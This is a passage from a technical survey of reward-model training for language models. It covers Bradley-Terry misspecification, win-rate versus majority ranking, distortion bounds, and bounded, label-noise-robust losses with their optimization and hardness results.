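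Other ways of choosing pairs can hide the conflict. If annotators never compare B with C, a reward fits the remaining two pairs exactly by placing A above B by 0.20 and above C by 0.41. This reward ranks A first but predicts that 55% of annotators prefer B to C, when 95% do. Pukdee and colleagues define a Bradley-Terry representation only over pairs that occur in the data, so by their definition the reward model is not misspecified. The logistic fit weights each pair by its frequency, so the learned reward depends on how pairs are sampled as well as on annotators' preferences.

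Pukdee and colleagues also show how to build preference data that a scalar reward can always match. If the winning response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response comes independently from another, p₋, the Bradley-Terry model holds with reward log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). A developer can do this by pairing outputs from a good generator with outputs from a bad one. The reward then measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce a given response. Editing a bad response to produce the good one breaks the independence, and Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations of independence as a warning of misspecification.

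The winning and losing responses can be dependent even when a scalar reward reproduces the preferences. If a prompt has only two possible responses, knowing the winner reveals the loser, so the two are dependent, yet the Bradley-Terry model fits any single pair. The model requires only that the ratio of how often y beats y′ to how often y′ beats y equal h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h, which is a weaker condition than independence.

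In a synthetic experiment with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained the same network on Bradley-Terry preferences and on a version altered so that no scalar reward could reproduce it. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley-Terry data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, but the researchers had chosen the alteration to leave that target unchanged. The experiment therefore confirms that the probability error persists but does not test whether misspecification changes the ranking.

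The choice of training pairs also affects how reliably training finds the target. Pukdee and colleagues capture this with a dataset's connectivity, which compares how much two rewards in the class differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the test responses. The first quantity is the average squared difference between the score differences they assign to each training pair, and the second is the variance of the gap between their scores on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first to the second over any two rewards in the class. If it is near zero, two rewards can be almost indistinguishable on the training pairs and still differ on the test responses. Their error bound divides both the sampling error and the misspecification error by connectivity.

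They then trained linear reward heads on frozen Llama-3.1-8B embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, both focused on safety, gave the worst results. But this is weak evidence that low connectivity was the cause, because there were only four datasets and they also differed in subject matter. PKU-SafeRLHF also did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having a quarter of the connectivity. The test labels came from another scalar reward model and therefore contain no cycles, so this experiment cannot reveal errors caused by restricting rewards to scalars.

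### Win rate or majority order?

Putting B first may not be a mistake. Suppose every annotator has a consistent ranking of the three responses. Only 5% prefer C to B, so at most 5% rank B last. Of the 40% who prefer C to A, all rank A last except those with the order C, A, B, who are at most 5% of all annotators. Although a small majority like A best, at least 35% therefore rank it last, compared with at most 5% for B.

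For instance, 55% of annotators might rank the responses A, B, C, 35% B, C, A, 5% B, A, C and 5% C, B, A. If each annotator values their first, second and third choices at 1, ½ and 0, the averages are 0.575 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.225 for C, which equal their win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a response's win rate is its average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings. They also show that, under mild conditions, the order by win rate matches the order by average utility if annotators' utilities differ from the average only by independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Win rates exist even when majority preferences form a cycle and so give no overall order.

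The argument depends on how strongly people feel, which a single comparison does not record. If the 55% who rank A first value B at 0.2 instead of 0.5, B's average utility falls to 0.535 and A's stays at 0.575, but every comparison comes out as before. Average utility now agrees with the majority order, while the fitted reward still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utility. Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. That information has a low win rate, although it is worth a great deal to the few who need it.

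Conflicting preferences can also come from different instructions to annotators. HH-RLHF combines comparisons based on helpfulness with others based on harmlessness, and the reward model's input does not indicate which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of a safe response and a harmful response to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both kinds of data did so 25.1% of the time. They also trained a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%.

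### How much average utility can be lost

Annotators' mistakes give some information about how strong their preferences are, because people rarely err when they care a lot. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this information to limit the loss in average utility. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows an individual Bradley-Terry model, choosing y over y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))). The pooled preferences generally do not follow a Bradley-Terry model, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the highest attainable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

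With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

even with unlimited users. The proof uses a small minority with utility 1 for one response and 0 for the rest, and a majority with a tiny utility for every response except that one. The groups' sizes are balanced so that every pair splits 50–50, which leaves nothing in the data to identify the response with the highest average utility. If users choose their least preferred response over their favorite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

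When the policy may move any distance from the reference policy, RLHF and DPO choose the response with the highest win rate. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of both methods is then at most D², or about 5.5 for this k, and always worse than D for three or more responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average, achieves a distortion of exactly D. In the three-response example it would always choose A, so this worst-case criterion gives some support to the majority winner, though it does not show that A has the higher average utility there.

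A limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy can increase RLHF's distortion. Suppose most comparisons involve a response c that the reference policy almost never produces. The rewards of two other responses, a and b, then mainly reflect how each does against c. The policy can't move much probability to c, so it has to choose between a and b using rewards that are only weakly related to which of them users prefer. Gölz and colleagues construct such cases where the distortion grows exponentially with k. The construction needs a large mismatch between the sampled responses and the reference policy, and they leave open what happens when the two coincide.

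If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues see a risk there because the leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

A developer who knows something about each user need not give everyone the same response. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an algorithm that achieves the bound D for every group in a chosen list at once, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating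 one comparison per person for training and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

A developer who knows nothing about individual users can replace the single reward with several. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a weighted set of rewards in which the total weight of those that score y above y′ matches the share of annotators who prefer y. Four rewards, one for each ranking in the population above, reproduce the 55%, 95% and 60% exactly, which no single Bradley-Terry reward can do. Three rewards reproduce the cycle. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε is enough to achieve a mean squared error of ε in these shares, although finding a perfect match is NP-hard. Many populations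 produce the same shares, so the rewards in such a set need not correspond to actual groups of annotators.

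## Bounded losses: what the ramp and sigmoid losses guarantee

Convex losses failed in the earlier examples because the penalty for a badly misranked pair can grow without limit. A bounded loss levels off, so no comparison can add more than a fixed amount to the total loss. Such a loss cannot be convex, which makes its minimum hard to find, and its guarantees assume that training has found the global minimum.

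### The two losses and their relatives

With an adjustable width ρ, the ramp loss is

φ(u) = min(1, max(0, 1 − u/ρ)).

It equals 1 on every misranked pair, falls in a straight line as the margin rises from 0 to ρ, and is 0 from there on. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, call it the ρ-margin loss. The sigmoid loss with temperature T is

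φ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(u/T)).

This is a smooth step from 1 down to 0. It passes through ½ at a tie and gets steeper as T falls.

Statisticians have long used similar losses. ψ-learning, a large-margin method from the early 2000s, minimizes a loss with essentially the same shape as the ramp. Wu and Liu truncated the hinge loss in 2007 to make support vector machines robust to outliers. *Policy Learning for Optimal Individualized Dose Intervals* (Chen, Li and Yu, 2022) uses a truncated hinge to learn safe dose ranges for patients, and proves that the risk of the learned rule converges to that of the best rule in the class. The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^(2u))², comes from boosting and is the squared error of a predicted probability.

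### The ramp loss in one line

Suppose some model f\* in the class ranks all but a share ν of the labeled pairs correctly with a margin of at least ρ. The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss. It is also never above the margin loss, which is 1 when u < ρ and 0 otherwise. If f̂ minimizes the ramp risk, then

error of f̂ ≤ ramp risk of f̂ ≤ ramp risk of f\* ≤ ν.

The argument works for any class of models. With ρ = 1, ν = 2% and linear predictors whose best weight vector has length at most B = 19, the hinge guarantee of Ben-David and colleagues, (B + 1)ν, is 40%, and by their lower bound every convex loss has a worst-case error of at least 20%. In the same setting, the ramp minimizer's error is at most 2%. This bound doesn't depend on B because the ramp loss is no larger for a pair that is wrong by 19 than for a pair that is wrong by 1.

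The result is stronger if multiplying any model's scores by a positive number gives another model in the class. Scaling up the best ranker's scores brings its ramp loss to zero on every pair it ranks correctly, so its ramp risk falls towards its error rate. The lowest ramp risk in the class therefore equals the lowest error (counting ties as errors), and any model whose ramp risk is within ε of that minimum has an error within ε of the best. This holds in the well-specified, optimally predictable and agnostic cases. Minimizing the ramp loss over such a class is thus as hard as minimizing the 0-1 loss.

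The same conclusion follows from an H-consistency bound. In the one-feature example, where a reward model scores responses by length alone, the minimizability gap is 0.1 for both the ramp loss and the 0-1 loss. Since Γ(t) = t for the ramp loss with unlimited weights, the error left after perfect training, Γ(M_φ(H)) − M(H), is zero. For the logistic loss, the corresponding bound allowed an error of up to 99.6%.

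### The sigmoid loss and its temperature

The sigmoid loss differs from the 0-1 loss by 1/(1 + e^(|u|/T)), which is at most ½ and also at most e^(−|u|/T). For any δ > 0, we can apply the first limit to pairs with score differences of at most δ and the second to the rest. For a given model, the sigmoid risk therefore differs from the pairwise error by at most

½ · P(|score difference| ≤ δ) + e^(−δ/T).

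If 2% of a model's score differences are within 0.1 of zero and T = 0.02, its sigmoid risk and its error differ by at most 1.7 percentage points. As T falls, we can let δ shrink more slowly than T, so both terms of the bound go to zero unless the model produces exact ties. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing T by it, so in a class closed under scaling, scaling up any one model's scores also moves its sigmoid risk toward its error.

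To bound the minimizer's error, we need the limit to hold for every model in the class. If the difference is at most g for all of them, the sigmoid minimizer's error is at most 2g above the lowest in the class. But a class that contains models with very small scores has no useful g, because nearly all of those models' score differences are close to zero.

To see why this condition matters, suppose that reversals, the pairs in which the much shorter response wins, make up 40% of the one-feature example instead of 10%. A positive weight w still has the lowest error, 40%. But at T = 1, the sigmoid loss is lowest at w ≈ −4, where the error is 60%. That weight ranks the 40% correctly by a wide margin and misranks the other 60% by only 0.2, with a loss of about 0.55 each. The total risk is 0.337, while a large positive w cannot get below 0.4. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the weight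 −4T gives the same risk at every T. If we fix the size of w at 1, minimizing the sigmoid loss gives the correct sign once T is below about 0.03. The ramp loss avoids the problem without this restriction, because it equals 1 for every misranked pair, however small the margin.

The opposite restriction, an upper limit on the scores with a fixed temperature, causes a different failure. When all margins are small compared with T, the sigmoid loss is almost the straight line ½ − u/(4T), so its minimizer follows the average feature difference, as it did for the convex losses. In the original example with 10% reversals, a weight limited to between −1 and 1, and T = 1, the sigmoid risk is 0.488 at w = −1 and 0.512 at w = 1, so training picks the wrong sign. It picks the right sign only if T is below about 0.17. Under the same weight limit, the ramp loss also picks the wrong sign at width ρ = 1,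 and picks the right one only if ρ is below 0.45.

Zhong's H-consistency bounds show the same dependence. If the largest attainable score difference on a pair is B, a score difference with the wrong sign raises the expected sigmoid loss by at least ½ tanh(B/(2T)) times the majority's lead, so Γ(t) = 2t/tanh(B/(2T)). With B = 0.1, a bracketed term of 0.02 allows an error term of 0.80 at T = 1 but only 0.04 at T = 0.01. The minimizability gap remains in the bound at any temperature.

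### The earlier examples again

The table gives the error of each loss's global minimizer on the labels, with no constraint on the weights or scores. For the two bounded losses, an entry may be a limit that the error approaches as the model's scores grow.

| Example | Lowest error in the class | Logistic | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, 10% reversals | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
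| One feature, 40% reversals | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Long and Servedio's four pairs, 10% flips | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Responses A, B and C, with B winning most comparisons | 30% | 33% | 30% | 30% |

In the four-pair example, the weights (20, 0) give every pair a margin of at least 1, so only the flipped labels, 10% of the total, add to their loss. By the one-line argument, the ramp minimizer's error on the noisy labels is then at most 10%, which requires ranking all four pairs correctly.

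In the last example, both bounded losses rank the majority winner, A, first, while the logistic loss ranks B first. This is an improvement only if the developer wants the majority order rather than the order by win rate.

### Random label flips

The sigmoid loss has a further property that protects it from label noise. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, call for a loss that satisfies the symmetry condition

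φ(u) + φ(−u) = K

for every u and some constant K. For the sigmoid loss, K = 1.

Suppose each label is flipped with the same probability ε < ½. A comparison with margin u then has an expected loss of

(1 − ε)φ(u) + εφ(−u) = (1 − ε)φ(u) + ε(K − φ(u)) = (1 − 2ε)φ(u) + εK.

Averaged over comparisons, any model's noisy risk is (1 − 2ε) times its clean risk plus a constant. The flips therefore don't change how the models rank by risk, and the same model minimizes both. This holds even if the model class contains no good ranker, and the developer doesn't need to know ε. If 10% of labels are flipped, differences in risk between models shrink to 80% of their clean size, so training needs more data to detect them.

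The ρ-margin ramp violates the symmetry condition near a tie, where φ(u) + φ(−u) rises from 1 to 2. Ghosh and colleagues use a ramp centered on zero, which satisfies the condition. In a class closed under scaling, the ρ-margin ramp is still immune, because minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the 0-1 loss, which is symmetric except at ties.

A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. If φ is convex, then φ(−u) is convex too, but symmetry makes it equal to K − φ(u), which is concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. The decreasing straight line is the unhinged loss, 1 − u, which van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proposed in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* as a convex loss that is robust to uniform label flips. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because it has no lower bound. They also show that its solution matches that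 of a strongly regularized support vector machine, so strong regularization makes most standard methods robust to such noise.

Minimizing the unhinged loss can produce a poor model, with or without flips. The sigmoid loss does better in the one-feature example with 10% reversals because, unlike the unhinged loss, it is bounded.

*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) applies the symmetry argument to AUC, the share of positive–negative pairs that a score ranks correctly. This problem is closer to reward modeling because the loss depends on a difference of two scores. Suppose a developer has two pools of examples, one 65% positive and the other 45% positive, and treats them as if they were purely positive and purely negative. With a symmetric loss, the resulting risk is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.2 times the clean AUC risk plus a constant, so both risks have the same minimizer.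 With other losses, the minimizers can differ. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) compared eight losses using these proportions, of which only the sigmoid and unhinged losses are symmetric. The 2021 review concludes that the symmetric losses were preferable.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) swap the two responses in preference data to reduce label flips that favor one position to uniform flips. This works when the order of the responses is random.

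### When flips depend on the pair

Annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. If the flip rate on pair i is ε_i, the derivation above gives that pair a weight of 1 − 2ε_i in the noisy risk. A pair with 10% flips counts four times as much as one with 40%, so the noisy minimizer can differ from the clean one.

Ghosh and colleagues show that label noise does limited damage when some model in the class fits the clean labels well. Let r be the lowest clean risk in the class under a nonnegative symmetric loss. The model that minimizes risk on the noisy labels has a clean risk of at most r/(1 − 2ε_max), where ε_max is the highest flip rate on any pair. If ε_max is 40%, the bound is 5r. Since a misranked pair has a sigmoid loss of at least ½, the model's error on clean labels is at most 10r under that loss.

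This result also applies to ordinary disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues observe that we can treat the majority label on each input as correct and every minority label as a flip. If 70% of annotators prefer y to y′, the flip rate on that pair is 30%. An optimally predictable class is then one that can fit the "clean" labels perfectly. If the class is also closed under scaling, r is zero, so minimizing the sigmoid loss finds a ranker that agrees with every majority, as long as no majority is arbitrarily close to one half. Long and Servedio, and Cheng and Duchi, showed that convex losses cannot guarantee this.

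If no model in the class fits the clean labels, even minimizing the 0-1 loss can select the wrong model when label flips are uneven. In the one-feature example with 40% reversals, a positive weight is right on 60% of clean labels. If annotators flip 30% of the labels on the pairs it gets right and none on the others, it agrees with 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the noisy labels, and a negative weight agrees with 58%. Because the negative weight fits the noisy labels better, a different loss won't help, and the developer needs better labels or a richer model class.

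### Small changes to the input

A developer may also want a ranking that stays correct under small changes to the responses' features. The adversarial 0-1 loss counts a pair as an error if some change of size at most γ can make the model misrank it. For a linear model whose weight vector has length 1, the worst such change lowers the margin by γ, so the loss is a step at u = γ.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that no continuous function of the margin is consistent with this loss for linear models of that kind. For any such surrogate, they construct a distribution on which low surrogate risk within the class does not lead to the lowest adversarial error. The result covers both bounded and convex losses. The labels in their construction follow a linear rule with flips that vary across the input space.

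One experiment illustrates the theorem with points spread evenly around a circle, where a quarter of the labels in one quadrant are wrong. The ramp and sigmoid minimizers point in nearly the same direction as the hinge and logistic minimizers, about 37 degrees from the best direction. The ramp and hinge losses both give an error of 52.6%, close to the optimum of 50.0%. In a second experiment, a perfectly robust classifier exists, but its margins are only about 0.11. The standard ramp loss gives an adversarial error of 7.8%, slightly worse than the hinge loss at 7.0%. Making the ramp narrow enough to give the robust classifier zero loss reduces the error to zero. A suitable width can therefore make the ramp loss work on particular data, but no single width works for all distributions.

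For unrestricted models, the ramp loss regains its advantage. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) analyzes the worst surrogate loss over all allowed changes to the input. Minimizing this worst-case loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when a confident guess on an evenly split pair can have a lower average loss than a tie. The ramp loss meets this condition because its average loss is ½ for a confident guess and 1 for a tie. Convex losses never meet it, and neither do symmetric losses, for which both averages equal K/2. Shifting the sigmoid to 1/(1 + e^(u − τ)) with τ > 0 raises the loss for a tie and satisfies the condition, but the loss is then no longer exactly symmetric. With τ = 2 and unlimited weights, the shifted sigmoid also selects the correct sign in the example with 40% reversals, because the loss for near-ties is now about 0.88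 instead of ½.

### What bounded losses give up

Mohri and Zhong derive an error bound by adding a margin. For models with limited scores, increasing the margin does not improve this bound when the loss is bounded. They infer that bounded losses, such as generalized cross-entropy, (1 − σ(u)^q)/q with q between 0 and 1, offer weaker guarantees than heavy-tailed losses.

But this compares upper bounds, not the errors of trained models. In the one-feature example with 10% reversals, the cubic hinge minimizer has an error rate of 90% and the ramp minimizer 10%. The ramp loss also needs no added margin, because the same bound can reach zero if the ramp is no wider than the largest score difference the model can produce. A developer whose model has bounded scores should therefore narrow the ramp and leave the margin at zero.

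A more serious drawback is that the scores stop measuring how strong a preference is. Under a symmetric loss, the expected loss on a pair is (2η − 1)φ(z) plus a constant, where z is the score difference. If η is above one half, the best z minimizes φ(z), whether the majority is 51% or 99%. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that when outputs are limited to between 0 and 1, the best output is 1 for one majority and 0 for the other. Score differences therefore no longer estimate log-odds, and a developer who needs preference probabilities has to estimate them separately.

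A bounded loss can still preserve this information. The Savage loss is bounded, but the score that minimizes its expected value is half the log-odds, so an unrestricted model trained on it recovers η. However, the Savage loss is not symmetric, and label flips pull its estimated probabilities towards one half.

Bounded losses also provide little gradient on the pairs that the model most needs to correct. At T = 1, the slope of the sigmoid loss has magnitude 0.25 at a tie but 0.007 at a margin of −5, where the logistic loss has a slope of magnitude 0.99. At a temperature of 0.1, the sigmoid's slope is already down to 0.0005 at a margin of −1. The ρ-margin ramp has zero slope on misranked pairs. These small gradients keep mislabeled comparisons from dominating training, but they also limit the influence of correctly labeled pairs that the model has badly wrong. In the one-feature example with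 10% reversals, gradient descent on the sigmoid loss from w = 0 moves to a local minimum near w = −1.9, where the error is 90%, and never reaches the positive weights that would reduce it to 10%.

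## Minimizing a non-convex loss: annealing, convex decompositions and hardness

To see what keeps gradient descent from the global minimum of a bounded loss, take the one-feature example with 10% reversals and write the sigmoid loss as 1/(1 + e^(ku)), where the sharpness k is 1/T. The risk is then

0.9/(1 + e^(0.05kw)) + 0.1/(1 + e^(−kw)),

which depends only on the product kw.

| kw | Sigmoid risk | Pairwise error | |
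|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | 0.484 | 90% | local minimum |
| 0 | 0.500 | tie | usual starting point |
| 1.9 | 0.516 | 10% | top of the barrier |
| 5.9 | 0.484 | 10% | level with the local minimum |
| 100 | 0.106 | 10% | |
| → ∞ | → 0.100 | 10% | infimum |

The barrier is only 0.03 higher than the local minimum, but gradient descent started anywhere below kw = 1.9, including at zero, ends on the wrong side of it.

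### Annealing

A common remedy is to begin with a loss so smooth that it has few local minima and then sharpen it gradually. The idea dates from the 1980s, when it went by the names continuation method, graduated non-convexity and mean field annealing, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Viewpoint of Graduated Optimization* (2023). For the sigmoid loss, the algorithm is:

1. Fix the length of the weight vector, and choose k small enough that the loss is nearly a straight line over the model's score differences.
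2. Minimize the risk by gradient descent.
3. Multiply k by a constant, such as 2 or 10, and minimize again from the weights just found.
4. Stop when the sigmoid risk is close to the pairwise error.

Without the first step, annealing does not help in the one-feature example. The risk depends only on kw, so sharpening the loss moves the local minimum to w = −1.9/k, and the weight shrinks towards zero without changing sign.

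Restricting w to between −1 and 1 does not help either. Annealing starts at w = −1, and once k exceeds 1.9, the minimum it follows moves to −1.9/k. The global minimum jumps to w = 1 when k reaches about 5.9, but gradient descent cannot jump with it. At k = 200, w ≈ −0.01 and the error is still 90%.

Annealing succeeds on Long and Servedio's four pairs, again with γ = 0.05 and 10% of labels flipped. With the weight vector's length fixed at 1, angles between −11 and 45 degrees from the first feature's axis rank all four pairs correctly, while the logistic minimizer lies at about 50 degrees. The minimizer of the sigmoid loss starts at 7 degrees, when k is small and the loss is nearly linear. As k grows, its angle rises to about 30 degrees near k = 6 and then falls below 1 degree by k = 200, staying within the correct range throughout.

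Annealing starts from the average feature difference, as the unhinged loss does. That average points in a good direction for the four pairs but the wrong one for the one-feature data. Annealing can correct a bad start only if the minimum moves continuously to a better point.

### Experiments with smoothed 0-1 losses

Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, tested an annealed sigmoid loss on linear classifiers. Their algorithm starts from the weights of a support vector machine (SVM) and raises the sigmoid's steepness, k, from 2 to 20 to 200. At each stage, it runs gradient descent, then searches for a lower risk by changing one weight at a time, at first in steps of 0.2 up to a distance of 8. If the search finds a lower risk, gradient descent resumes from the new weights.

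This search would succeed on the one-feature example. The SVM weight is −1, and gradient descent at k = 2 moves it to about −0.96. Adding 4 to the weight lowers the risk slightly, from 0.484 to 0.482, and adding 8 lowers it to 0.40. The improvement comes entirely from the jump across the barrier, not from the sharpening. But searching one weight at a time can miss improvements that require changing several together, and it is impractical for a network with billions of weights.

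Nguyen and Sanner compared the method with an SVM and with branch and bound, an exact search that they stopped after 300 seconds. The table shows mistakes on the original training data, then error on held-out data after they added 10% noise, including outliers.

| Dataset (examples, features) | Mistakes: SVM | Annealed sigmoid | Branch and bound | Held-out error: SVM | Annealed sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
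| Breast (683, 10) | 18 | 13 | 10 | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| Liver (345, 6) | 99 | 89 | 95 | 42.6% | 40.9% |
| Cmc (1,473, 9) | 464 | 418 | 459 | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| Heart (270, 13) | 39 | 27 | 25 | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Indian (583, 10) | 154 | 146 | 148 | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| Pima (768, 8) | 166 | 156 | 161 | 28.6% | 25.7% |
| Sonar (208, 60) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.3% | 27.7% |

The annealed loss made fewer training mistakes on every dataset that the SVM could not separate. Its benefit on held-out data is much less certain. It did better on five of the seven noisy datasets, but every difference is smaller than the reported standard deviations. Without the added outliers, the methods performed about equally.

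Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2022), in *EXACT*, smooth the 0-1 loss by adding Gaussian noise to the model's scores and maximizing the expected accuracy. A small change in a score then changes the probability of a correct answer, so the gradient is no longer zero. (*On Expected Accuracy* (2019) instead takes the expectation over the model's own predicted probabilities. For a logistic model of pairs, this gives exactly the sigmoid loss with T = 1.)

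Their toy example translates into a reward model with one free weight b and three pairs, whose margins are b + 0.25, b and 0.25 − b. Any b between 0 and 0.25 ranks all three correctly. The logistic loss is lowest at b ≈ 0.7 and the hinge loss between 0.75 and 1, so both misrank the third pair. With noise of standard deviation 1 on the score difference, the smoothed loss has its minimum even further away, at b ≈ 1.98. But reducing the noise to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 moves the minimum to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.125. The smoothed loss has only one minimum at each noise level, so annealing follows it to a correct ranking. Starting at b = 0.7 with noise of 0.05 would fail, because the slope there is about 10⁻¹⁷. The example puts the convex losses at a disadvantage by fixing the scale of the scores. A logistic model free to scale them up would also rank all three pairs correctly.

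Karpukhin and colleagues found that if the model learns its own noise level, the noise shrinks quickly and training settles in a nearby, usually poor, optimum, so they reduce the noise on a slow schedule. They also cap the margins in the loss, because very large initial noise flattens the optima. With linear models on ten tabular datasets, their method had the best or joint-best training accuracy on nine. It had the best or joint-best test accuracy on only six, compared with seven for a standard implementation of logistic regression. Its largest test gains over the next-best method were about 2 to 3 points, on two datasets.

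*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to the starting temperature. The paper trains decision trees whose branches are sigmoid functions, then sharpens the branches into yes-or-no rules. The trees trained poorly at fixed low temperatures because the gradients were unstable, and an unnecessarily high starting temperature also reduced performance. The paper recommends choosing the starting temperature from the range of the input features. In a reward model, the corresponding quantity is the spread of score differences.

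Another approach is to learn the smooth loss. In *Learning Surrogate Losses*, Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme (2019) train a second network to imitate the error rate near the model's current parameters, alternating ten updates of this network with three of the model. They report that this produced more accurate models than existing surrogates did on nine datasets. An exact local copy of the 0-1 loss would be flat almost everywhere, so any useful slope must come from the second network's smoothing. Following that slope is not guaranteed to take the model across a barrier in the loss.

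### Splitting the ramp loss into convex parts

The ramp loss allows a different strategy, because it is the difference of two convex functions:

min(1, max(0, 1 − u)) = max(0, 1 − u) − max(0, −u).

The first term is the hinge loss. The second is a hinge shifted to start at zero, and subtracting it cancels the growth of the first on misranked pairs. The concave-convex procedure replaces the subtracted part with a straight line at each step, which leaves a convex problem. Collobert, Sinz, Weston and Bottou applied it to the ramp loss in *Trading Convexity for Scalability* (2006). It works as follows:

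1. Fit the model with the hinge loss.
2. Mark the comparisons that the current model misranks.
3. Keep the hinge loss for the unmarked comparisons. For each marked one, add u to the hinge loss, which gives max(1, u).
4. Minimize the new total, which is convex for a linear model, and return to step 2. Stop when the ramp risk no longer falls.

The straight line touches the concave part at the current model and lies on or above it everywhere else. The new total is therefore an upper bound on the ramp risk and equals it at the current model, so minimizing this total cannot raise the ramp risk. The procedure must stop because there are finitely many ways to mark the comparisons.

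The replacement loss max(1, u) is flat up to a margin of 1, so marked comparisons no longer pull the model towards ranking them correctly. This helps if the hinge fit is mostly right and the marked comparisons are mislabeled, but if the fit is mostly wrong, the procedure discards good data. In the one-feature example, the hinge fit has w = −1 and misranks the common pairs, which are 90% of the data. Step 3 drops them, and w = −1 already fits the remaining 10%, so the procedure stops immediately with 90% error. Starting from w = 1, it drops the rare pairs and reaches an optimal weight of 20 or more in one step.

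The procedure also fails on Long and Servedio's four pairs. With 10% of labels flipped, the hinge loss is lowest at weights (1, 3.8), which misrank both penalizers, and the procedure then drops most of the penalizers' correct labels. Annealing worked on these data because it started from the average feature difference rather than the hinge fit.

### Exact search

Mixed-integer programming can find the true minimum. It gives each comparison i a variable zᵢ that is 0 or 1 and minimizes the sum of the zᵢ, subject to

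uᵢ ≥ 1 − M zᵢ.

If zᵢ = 0, the model must rank the pair correctly with a margin of at least 1. If zᵢ = 1, the constraint has no effect as long as M is large enough. M = B + 1 is enough for a model whose score differences cannot exceed B.

Solvers usually begin by letting each zᵢ be a fraction, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the number of mistakes. The smallest fraction allowed is max(0, 1 − uᵢ)/M, so this first step minimizes the hinge loss divided by M. In the one-feature example with B = 20, the bound is 0.945/21 = 4.5%, less than half the true minimum of 10%. The solver closes the gap by fixing some variables at 0 or 1 and solving again, and in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each comparison.

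Nguyen and Sanner's experiments show how quickly exact search becomes impractical. Their branch-and-bound method assigns the examples furthest from the SVM's boundary first and uses geometry to deduce others. On the 1,473 examples of Cmc, it still made 459 mistakes after 300 seconds, while the annealed sigmoid reached 418 in about one second. They also tried an exact search over the boundaries that pass through D of the N data points, where D is the number of features. Pima, with 768 examples and eight features, has about 3 × 10¹⁸ such boundaries. Faster computers and better solvers extend these limits, but preference datasets have tens of thousands of comparisons, and reward models have thousands of features even in the last layer. Exact search is more useful for checking other methods on small problems.

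### Why no algorithm works in general

The difficulty extends beyond these algorithms. Learning theorists call a linear classifier a half-space because it divides the input space with a flat boundary. A linear reward model is a half-space applied to feature differences. The goal in agnostic learning is to find a classifier whose error is close to opt, the lowest error of any half-space, without assuming anything about how the labels arise.

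A proper learner must return a half-space. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) credits Feldman and colleagues with proving that even weak proper learning, which only requires doing slightly better than a coin flip, is NP-hard. It credits Guruswami and Raghavendra with proving the same for binary features.

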